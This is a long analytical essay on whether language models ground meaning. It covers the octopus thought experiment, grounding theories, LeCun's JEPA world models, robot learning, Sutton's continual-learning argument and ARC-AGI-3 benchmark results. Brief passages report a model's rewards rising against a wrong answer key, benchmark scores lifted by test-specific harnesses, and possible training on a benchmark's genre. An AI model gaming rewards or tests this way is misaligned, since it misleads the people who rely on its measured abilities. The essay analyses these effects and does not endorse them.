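Bender and Koller's example has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict each person's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only offer vague praise. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, and noted that the language model GPT-2 had answered a similar plea with "You're not going to get away with this!"

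The octopus thought experiment has fared badly as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the islander never notices the substitution. Readers may still have the intuition that the octopus's words mean nothing, but that intuition no longer predicts any failure.

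Bender and Koller also considered a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion: a program that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, and does so as well as programs that learn from paired translations. They suggested that accurate translation might then not require understanding. That position is consistent, but a critic who gives the same response for every task no longer claims that the missing meaning limits performance.

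They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. Children seem to learn language through joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, because language models learn grammar from passive exposure to text, while the same evidence suggests that children don't learn it passively.

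Another reply is to dispute the second premise. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) describes two versions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the text a model reads isn't bare form, because its words have a history of use by people who were talking about things. Steffen Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of names through this history, much as people do. Someone who has heard the name "Peano" in conversation can refer to the mathematician by asking who Peano was, even if they never met him and know little about him.

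The reply shows that reference doesn't require personal acquaintance, but it doesn't explain how an inherited reference could influence what a model writes. Rhee objects that a historical connection isn't enough to account for reference, which also involves telling cases apart, accepting corrections and keeping track of a topic. A speaker who uses "Paris" competently, for example, can distinguish the city in France from the one in Texas. Rhee thinks training turns the traces of such abilities in human writing into stable numerical relations, so models may have a derivative kind of reference without human understanding.

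Bender and Koller also limit the octopus argument to systems that learn by predicting strings, which matters for models trained with a verifier. In one of their examples, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then say what a program outputs without having seen one run. Colleagues objected that the code would include unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to identify and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding in addition to the form". RLVR goes further, since it runs the programs the model writes and adjusts the model according to the results.

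### Five things called grounding

"Grounding" has several meanings in this debate, and a model can have one kind without another. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

| Kind | What it connects the word "cup" to | Does a text-only model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Cups in the world | Disputed |
| Sensorimotor | Internal records of seeing, touching or lifting cups | No |
| Relational | Other words, such as "mug" and "drink" | Yes |
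| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by it | Partly, when it can ask and adjust |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about cups | Yes, in its weights or a database |

The entries in the last column are simplified, but they show why people talk past one another. An engineer who connects a model to a database of facts may say that its answers are now grounded, while a philosopher replies that nothing has changed. Both are right, because they mean different things by "grounded".

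Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem. A dictionary already provides relational grounding. Communicative grounding helps two speakers agree on a reference, so it presupposes that their words can refer. They also set aside sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution. Linking the word "cup" to an image of a cup connects one internal state to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a cup. Harnad himself had written that a sensory copy of an object no more means that object than the picture in a camera does. Adding a camera to a language model therefore doesn't settle whether its words refer to anything.

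The philosophy journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, though the causal chain connecting them may be long and indirect. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. A smoke alarm set off by toast is in error because its designers built it to detect fires. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't be in error because nothing selected it for that function.

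On this view, text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments, though they admit that complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference. For the second condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including popular falsehoods such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When developers then train the model to answer accurately, success depends on the facts. Training preserves the internal states that help the model answer correctly, so those states now have the function of carrying information about the world.

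They add, more tentatively, that pretraining might sometimes be enough when the subject has strict rules. Keeping track of the board helps a network predict legal moves in a board game, and Othello-GPT did keep track of it.

Critics think this sets the standard too low. Wolfgang Stegemann commented under the post that a thermometer also correlates with temperature but understands nothing. His objection only partly applies, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything or has a mind. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states produce the right behaviour. The theory seems to imply that the controller's states are about the temperature or speed it regulates. If we accept that, being about something requires little, and a model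 could meet that requirement while lacking nearly everything people associate with understanding.

### What a verifier connects a model to

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss training for helpfulness and accuracy in general. We can also use their second condition to ask what RLVR in particular could ground, because a verifier sets a standard of success and training keeps whatever meets it. Training favours the states that differ between accepted and rejected attempts.

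Programs are the clearest case. When a model predicts what its code will do and a computer then runs the code, the result is a physical event that nobody had to describe. If the model has an internal state that tracks whether a list is empty, and training preserves that state because it prevents crashes, then the state meets both conditions about as well as anything inside a machine could.

Numbers are a harder case, because a number does not cause anything and the verifier only compares one numeral with another. Still, a state that tracks whether a total is odd or even can help a model get sums right, whatever the sums describe. The philosophical difficulty is not specific to models, since people think about numbers without any physical contact with them either.

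Rewarding a model for correct answers about cups need not teach it what cups are like. Suppose a training problem says that a shelf holds five cups, two fall off, and the model must say how many remain. The answer would still be 3 if the problem were about plates or an invented object called a blicket, so the reward doesn't depend on anything peculiar to cups. A question about how much water an upside-down cup will hold does depend on what cups are like, and practice on many such questions could select for states that carry this information. But those states would be linked to cups through the person who wrote the answer key. DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions worked this way, since the key recorded what other people had found out by experiment.

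An answer key can also be wrong. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a Llama model's rewards rose at much the same pace even when much of the key was wrong. On the selection account, the states that grew stronger in that model had the function of matching the key, and were not about the quantities in the problems. So whether a verifier grounds a model in its subject depends on how the model reaches the answers that pass, which we can't tell from the verdict alone.

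Luciano Floridi and his co-authors reject the claim that models are grounded at all. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), they argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

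P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and otherwise it contains a hallucination. If the sources support only the claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the model adds an exact figure for one particular summit, the figure is a hallucination, even if it happens to be right. Conversely, an answer that repeats an error in the sources counts as sound. People can also consult the world directly. In the diagram that Floridi and colleagues use, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, and the model has no such arrow.

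This describes a base model well. In their diagram, training runs from human writing to tokens, then to a dataset and finally to the model. RLVR adds the result of running a program or checking a proof, which the diagram leaves out and which need not occur in any human text. The objection that a model gets its grounding only through human writing is therefore weakest for programming and strongest for everyday objects.

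Both sides hold that a text model is linked to cups through people, but they disagree about whether such a link is enough. Harnad thinks it isn't. In his view, people can learn much of the world through other people's words only if they have grounded some words directly, and a text model has grounded none. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that reference is the kind of grounding that matters and argues that the problem remains unsolved. No behavioural test could decide between these positions, because the same predictions about what a text model will say follow from both.

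### How a network links a word to a scene

One can at least test whether a network learns by itself to connect words with the situations people use them in. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on transcripts of adults and children talking, with notes on what was happening around them. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so the networks started with no information linking "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

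A test item might describe a child asking for a new book and continue with the child saying "I love this". The researchers measured how much a matching note raises the probability of the right spoken word v, compared with a note about something else u:

G(v) = average of log [ P(v | note mentions v) / P(v | note mentions u) ]

If the network gives "book" a probability of 20 per cent after a note about a book and 5 per cent after a note about a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The study averaged this gain over 100 common nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

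The gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. Early on, the gain was largest for words that often appeared in the notes and speech together. That link then weakened while the gain kept growing, so counting which words occur together does not fully explain the gain. An older network, the LSTM, learned which words occur together but hardly used the notes.

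In a transformer with 12 layers, the link was concentrated around layers 7 to 9. A few attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, carried information from the note to the point where the network was about to produce the word. When the researchers switched off these heads, about seven on average, the right word's negative log probability rose from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, the word became less than half as probable. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed the value, which was then 4.76.

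Using photographs instead of the notes gave a similar but weaker result. Removing the relevant heads raised surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random ones raised it to 8.11. The team also found heads that behaved this way in LLaVA, a full-sized model for images and text, but could not yet test their role there systematically.

The experiment shows that predicting the next word is enough for a network to build a mechanism that searches the scene for a word's counterpart, but not that the word refers to anything outside the network. The "scene" in the main experiment was text, and Wu, Ma and colleagues accept that one can view this part of their work as a study of how symbols get connected to one another. In the table's terms, they found a relational link in the transcripts and something close to a sensorimotor one in the photographs. Harnad's question about what the image itself means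 remains open.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's argument avoids these disputes about meaning, because it is about quantities of data. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

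16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

through sight alone. A small child has thus taken in about twice as much data as the largest models, and most of it concerned how objects move, fall, break and hide one another. LeCun concludes that no system will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

The comparison is very sensitive to its assumptions. In early 2024 LeCun used a rate of 20 megabytes a second for sight and a smaller body of text, and he put the child ahead by a factor of 50. The table shows what happens to the totals under other assumptions:

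| Assumption | Text | Four years of sight |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures from early 2024 | 20 TB | 1,150 TB |
| His later figures | 60 TB | 115 TB |
| 3 bits of information per token; sight compressed a hundredfold | 7.5 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 3 bits per token; 10 bits a second from sight | 7.5 TB | 0.00007 TB |

The last two rows count information instead of raw bytes. Toby Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token reduces the text to an eighth of its size. Images should shrink far more, because a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration. The 10 bits a second come from a 2024 review by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated how fast people can turn what they perceive into decisions and actions. This rate surely understates how much a child takes in, because it leaves out what the child absorbs without acting on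 it. Even so, the ranking is weak evidence because it reverses when the unit changes.

LeCun has answered that redundancy is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find and could learn nothing from pure noise. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from the amount of data to how useful its regularities are. The number of bytes doesn't measure that usefulness, since a ten-word sentence can contain a discovery that took someone a year to make.

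People born blind provide a more direct test. They received none of the 115 terabytes, yet they grow up with ordinary common sense. They even know a good deal about sight. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that blind adults judge the similarity of verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" much as sighted adults do. In a separate study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people what animals look like. The two groups agreed fairly well about shape and texture, and least about colour, although colour is what sighted people most readily mention. The blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, rather than simply remembering what others had said.

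These findings show that common sense does not need sight, but not that it can come from text alone, because blind children also touch, hear and move, and they learn language from people in the same room. LeCun could restate his argument in terms of touch and movement, but he would need a new estimate of how much data they provide. The amount of data might also matter less than a child's ability to act on things and feel what happens.

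### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun's remedy is a network that learns from video by predicting what will happen, as a language model predicts text. Predicting every pixel works badly, because much of a scene is unpredictable in ways that don't matter. If a car at a junction may turn left or right, a network that minimises its average error over pixels will predict a blur of both. It also uses capacity to predict how each leaf moves.

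His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) leaves out the drawing. An encoder f turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, and does the same to the hidden or future part, y. A predictor g then tries to get from one list to the other, and training minimises

| g(f(x)) − f(y) |

The encoder can omit the leaves because the network doesn't have to reproduce them. But it could also turn every video into the same list, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Designers have to prevent this, for example by computing f(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that isn't adjusted directly by the error.

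V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a second predictor on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict the effects of movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal in the abstract space. It then takes a new camera image and repeats the process.

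The team tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. It picked up a cup in 65 per cent of attempts and a box in 25 per cent. With pictures of intermediate goals, it moved the cup to a new place in 80 per cent of attempts and the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation, moved them in 15 and 10 per cent of attempts. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a movement, compared with four minutes for a system that generated video. But it was sensitive to camera position and needed its goals as pictures.

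Two papers from March 2026 improved on this. *V-JEPA 2.1* reports a grasping success rate 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, describes a JEPA with 15 million weights, small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. It prevents the cheating described above by requiring the lists of numbers to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained vision models, with comparable success on fairly simple control tasks.

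These results support LeCun's view that prediction in an abstract space is an efficient way to learn about movement, but not his estimate of what is missing from text models. A million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet any four-year-old can pick up a box more reliably than V-JEPA 2 could. If the quantity of visual data were what mattered, V-JEPA 2 should have been much better at this than the child.

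Its grasp of everyday physics was also uneven. An earlier V-JEPA model could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, far better than models that predicted pixels or combined images with text. But in 2025 Meta's researchers built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tried scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people were right nearly every time. Training on images does not guarantee sound visual judgement either, since leading models that accept pictures still get some simple questions about them wrong.

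### Robots that learned from text and from handling things

Other developers start with models that have already learned from text and images, and teach them to produce movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two examples, Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models train jointly on images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. In 2023 the two had argued that attaching a language model to a robot would not change what the model's words are about if a separate controller produced the movements. In the newer systems, training keeps some internal states because they help the robot make "the world come out a certain way", which is the kind of selection Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires.

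In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested one of these models, π0.5, in homes it had never seen. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though it made mistakes. Less than 3 per cent of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks, and the rest included other robots' movements and much material from the web. When the company left out the web material, the robot became clearly worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object. Knowledge recorded in words and pictures evidently helped the robot handle real objects, which would be surprising if that knowledge had no connection with them.

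But web material alone did not teach the robot to grip a plate. The robot also needed recordings of robots doing such things, as every successful system has so far. Text seems to supply much of what people know about objects, such as which things belong in a sink, but much less of the skill of handling them, which people rarely write down and often can't describe.

Reinforcement learning can supply some of that skill. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 on its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, using success and failure labels and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The procedure differs from GRPO, but both train a model on checked outcomes, and here the check depends on a physical result. Rewarding a model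 only when there is coffee in the cup creates an incentive to keep track of the cup that arithmetic problems could not.

Such practice is slow because the robot must physically carry out each attempt, such as making an espresso, and somebody has to judge the results and clean up after failures. A simulator is faster but leaves out whatever its designers did not model, as Sutton objected. RLVR is therefore hard to apply in the physical world, though these experiments suggest that the difficulty lies more in the time and labor that attempts and checks require than in the learning method itself.

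## Whether intelligence must keep learning from its own actions

Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robot learns from a spilled cup only during training. Afterwards its weights stay fixed, as do those of nearly every language model in use. Sutton thinks such systems lack a central part of any mind. In his view, an intelligent being has a goal, acts to reach it, observes the consequences and never stops learning from them.

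### The argument from a big world

In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton objected to the phrase "continual learning", saying that until recently nobody thought there was any other kind of learning. He starts from animals. A squirrel gets past every obstacle around a bird feeder without being shown the right movements. A child can be told that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move her tongue to pronounce "Paris". Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who founded the company Oak Lab with him, added that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, a different sound would come out.

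This shows that imitation can't teach an animal everything. It is a weaker argument against language models, which, unusually, have trillions of examples to imitate in exactly the form of their own output.

Sutton argues from the big world hypothesis that learning must never stop, and he uses the same hypothesis to argue against synthetic data. The world contains many other minds, each about as complex as the agent's own, so an agent can only know the world approximately, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Suppose a system can store 1,000 facts in a world of a million, and a different 1,000 matter each month. A system that picked its facts at random and then stopped learning would know, on average, one of the facts it needed each month, while one that kept learning could know most of them.

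Developers can reply that pretraining favours widely useful facts, and that a model can look up the rest. The hypothesis shows that an agent must take in local information, but it doesn't show that the agent must change its weights to do so. Javed's best example in favour of changing weights is people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a written note could replace that practice.

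In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, described what should come after training on human text. Their agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and would use tools and sensors as well as words. Rewards would come from the environment, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a fitness agent, rather than from a person judging an action in advance. The agents would also plan in terms learned from experience, which might differ from human ones. RLVR already takes rewards from outside human judgement when it runs a program, and the long software tasks add tools, so it mainly lacks the long stream of experience.

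After interviewing Sutton in 2025 for *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarised Sutton's position as a prediction that developers will need a new architecture, however large language models become, because these models can't learn on the job. In Patel's summary, the new architecture will make a separate training phase unnecessary.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he put at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", a rough judgement not based on measurement. Much of the rest, in his account, is the ability to learn a model of the world and plan with it. He said the field had no examples of this but allowed that there might be one, and V-JEPA 2 looks like one. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is harder to refute. V-JEPA 2 plans small movements of an arm, whereas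 a person planning a trip uses abstractions such as flights and cities.

Sutton's proposed remedy is *The Oak Architecture*, which he presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Every part of an Oak agent would keep learning. The agent would form abstractions by picking out features of its experience and setting itself tasks based on them. He and Javed had not yet built it when they gave the interview.

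### Why networks forget, and why they stop learning

A developer could keep training a model on each new conversation, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network already knew. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and has learned the weights (1, 1, 0). Task A has the input (1, 1, 0) and the right answer 2, which the network gives. Task B has the input (1, 0, 1) and the right answer 0, but the network gives 1. Ordinary training divides the correction equally between w₁ and w₃, the weights whose inputs are 1 in task B, so the weights become (0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped to 1.5.

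The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, 1, −1) solve both. Real networks that forget when they learn two tasks in sequence can also typically do both when trained on both together, according to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025), so a lack of capacity is not the basic cause. Developers therefore mix old material with the new, or retrain the network from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

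Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would first give each weight its own step size, which determines how far that weight moves in an update. If w₁ in the example had a tiny step size, nearly all of the correction would go to w₃ and the network would retain task A. The hard part is finding which weights to protect, and Sutton wants the network to learn this along with everything else. He would also regularly add new random units and keep those that prove useful.

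*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) tests continual backpropagation, the method for adding units. With backpropagation, the standard way to compute weight changes, a network starts from random weights. During long training, many units become inactive or duplicate one another, and the network gets worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, because a network may remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn the next one. Continual backpropagation gives fresh random weights to a tiny proportion of the least-used units at every step.

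In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then a different pair, and so on through thousands of pairs. It classified up to 88 per cent of test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a network with no hidden layers. When trained with continual backpropagation, it kept its ability to learn. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed the difference.

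The most dramatic failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk using Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, though the task never changed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Continual backpropagation, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented the collapse.

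Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component. Their results are less clear-cut, because in the picture-pair experiment a penalty on large weights alone kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, without added randomness. They also did not test whether their remedy prevents forgetting. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, they kept training the network on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the results.

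All of these networks were tiny compared with language models. Javed doesn't think developers could apply the full method to an existing model, because the step sizes have to develop during training from the start. The claim that forgetting can be cured at the scale of a language model is still a prediction.

Limited versions of continual learning already exist. Javed accepts that the programming tool Cursor does this when it updates its autocomplete model on data from many users. Pooling the data protects the model from the damage a single example could do, but it also prevents a programmer from teaching her own copy something only she needs.

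### Can a model learn how to learn?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a language model can't avoid the need for new weights by learning from people how to pick things up as it goes. His example is a network trained to imitate a system like AlphaZero while that system learns. AlphaZero improves over millions of weight changes. The imitator's weights are fixed once its own training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary internal activity. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what a learning algorithm would know after a million steps is to run it for a million steps. He applies the same reasoning to a model that acquires its way of learning through RLVR.

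Byrnes intends the argument to be narrow and asks readers not to conclude from it that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. Suppose a model's training text contained nothing about the subject, but several textbooks on it were placed in the model's context window, the text it can use at one time. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person would spend weeks on the early chapters, and her brain would change until she could understand the later ones, whereas the model's weights would stay the same throughout.

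To produce one token, a model passes information through its layers in order, and a layer can't use what later layers computed for earlier tokens. If understanding eigenvectors takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model can't complete them in one pass.

A reader answered that a model can write notes for itself. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of thought allows far more steps than one pass. After working out what a matrix does, the model could write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and later passes would start from that. The reader agreed that current models do this badly but thought reinforcement learning might improve it by rewarding notes that help. Byrnes replied that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that someone given a page of her own finished notes before she had learned the subject would still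 need weeks to understand it.

The main question is how much of an understanding can be written down. A rule for multiplying two matrices is easy to write down, and a model that follows it step by step can get right answers with a poor grasp of why they matter. It is harder to write down how to see which of thirty related ideas will solve a new problem. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are extrapolating from what models do with smaller sets of new ideas.

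Another reader suggested Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, as a way around the dispute. It uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small correction to the model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning either. But it moves information from text into weights without a long training run, so the objection about fixed weights no longer applies in the same form.

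### What survives the end of a session

A blog post on Patel's interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, argues that continual learning can belong to a whole system even if the model inside it stays the same. The harness, the software around the model, can save notes and supply them later. The options keep different things:

| Where the learning goes | What it holds | After the session |
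|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the session, up to a limit | Gone, unless someone reopens the session |
| Summary of earlier text | Whatever the model chose to include | Gone, unless the harness saves it |
| Notes in a file | Whatever the model wrote down | Remains, but the model must read it again each time |
| Weights, changed by RLVR | Skills and habits from training | Remain, with nothing added from the session |

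Suppose a model spends a day repairing a company's payroll program. It finds that one test fails whenever the clocks change, and it writes this down. The next morning it can use the note, but it has lost whatever it didn't record, such as which parts of the program tend to break together. A human programmer would remember some of that without trying, and after a year would be much quicker than on her first day. After a year, the model's notes may be too long to read in one session, so it would have to search them or summarise them again.

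Baseten (2026), which trains and runs models for businesses, describes language models as amnesiacs for this reason. It argues that lasting memory has to move into the weights, and that this is feasible only if a model specialises, since remembering takes more resources the wider the subject. Baseten sells help with training specialised models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Notes also have an advantage over human memory, because a thousand copies of a model can read the same file an hour after one of them wrote it.

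RLVR in interactive environments gives a model a goal, actions and consequences, which is much of what Sutton asks for. After release, the model can still act and observe the results within a session, but they no longer change its weights. A company that collects the failures and trains a new version every few months is learning from experience, but slowly and with the help of engineers. A correction that a user makes in one session won't help her in the next unless someone saved it.

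Whether this makes the model less intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, though he could still learn some physical skills through practice. He continued to score above average on intelligence tests but could not live independently. His case suggests that a mind can reason well without forming lasting memories of new events, but still be severely limited.

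The practical limit worries even some optimists. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked Beren Millidge why the world might still lack superintelligent systems in 2036. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely, but said it could result from poor generalisation beyond the training environments combined with a failure to solve continual learning.

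### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning through action is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The model gets an instruction to win, but no explanation of what counts as winning or what any key does. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. In later levels, the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

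The foundation made 135 games. It published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The published games are easier than the others, so scores on them are not comparable with scores on the rest.

The score measures how economically a player learns. If people need h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model earns

min(1.15, h/a)²

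for that level, and nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The game score is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, with a cap at the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model completes three of five levels, matches people on the first and takes twice as many actions on the other two. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15 per cent.

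The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels. The human figure h is a median over only the people who finished the level. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives people a score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the published games. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, though its estimate fits the way the foundation chose the games.

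Models started near zero. The table gives scores on the 55 games for commercial testing, in the order in which the models were released:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9 |

The first score dates from March 2026, the score for Opus 5 from July and the last two from September.

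### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

Both of Astra's scores come from the same weights. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI provides to customers. It retains the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the older part when the record gets too long.

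OpenAI had found the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. With the two settings enabled, its score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

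A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would also play badly, however well she understood chess. Still, memory alone does not explain Astra's result, because Sol had the same two aids and scored 38.3 per cent on easier games. Astra's ability to work out an unfamiliar game must therefore be in its weights. What it has learned about a particular game is in the context, and the harness determines how much of that remains for the next move.

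With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the provider's. Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain may come from keeping a better record of the game rather than from preserving its reasoning. Changing the reasoning effort made a large difference to scores on the standard harness but hardly any on the provider's.

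A harness can also contain the solution. The foundation tested Opus 4.6 with software that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the published games. The model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, therefore distinguishes software made for the test from general settings that any customer can use. He considers the latter fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By this standard, 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score for Astra as OpenAI sells it, and 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

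At its highest effort setting, with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own. When it could also write programs, it built a simulator for each game. In a maze, it began with navigation, added rules for guards and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is learning a model and planning with it, the ability that Sutton said the field had not shown, though what Astra learns lasts only as long as the game and its files. Astra cost roughly $340 per game on the provider's harness, compared with about $13 for a human attempt.

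### What the speed of the rise shows

The best score went from 0.5 per cent to nearly 100 in under six months. Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. Players must complete the levels in order, so a weakness anywhere costs them everything that follows. Suppose a model always matches the human number of actions and has the same chance of completing each of five levels:

| Chance of completing each level | Average score |
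|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

The scores of a model that improves steadily will therefore appear to jump suddenly. Squaring has a similar effect, because a model that goes from using twice as many actions as a human to using the same number raises its score on a level from 25 per cent to 100. A sudden rise is poor evidence that developers found a missing ingredient, and a score near zero was poor evidence that there was one to find.

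Practice on similar games may explain another part. The foundation had warned that a company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them by RLVR, since a program can check whether the player has won. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic did and provides no evidence about Astra.

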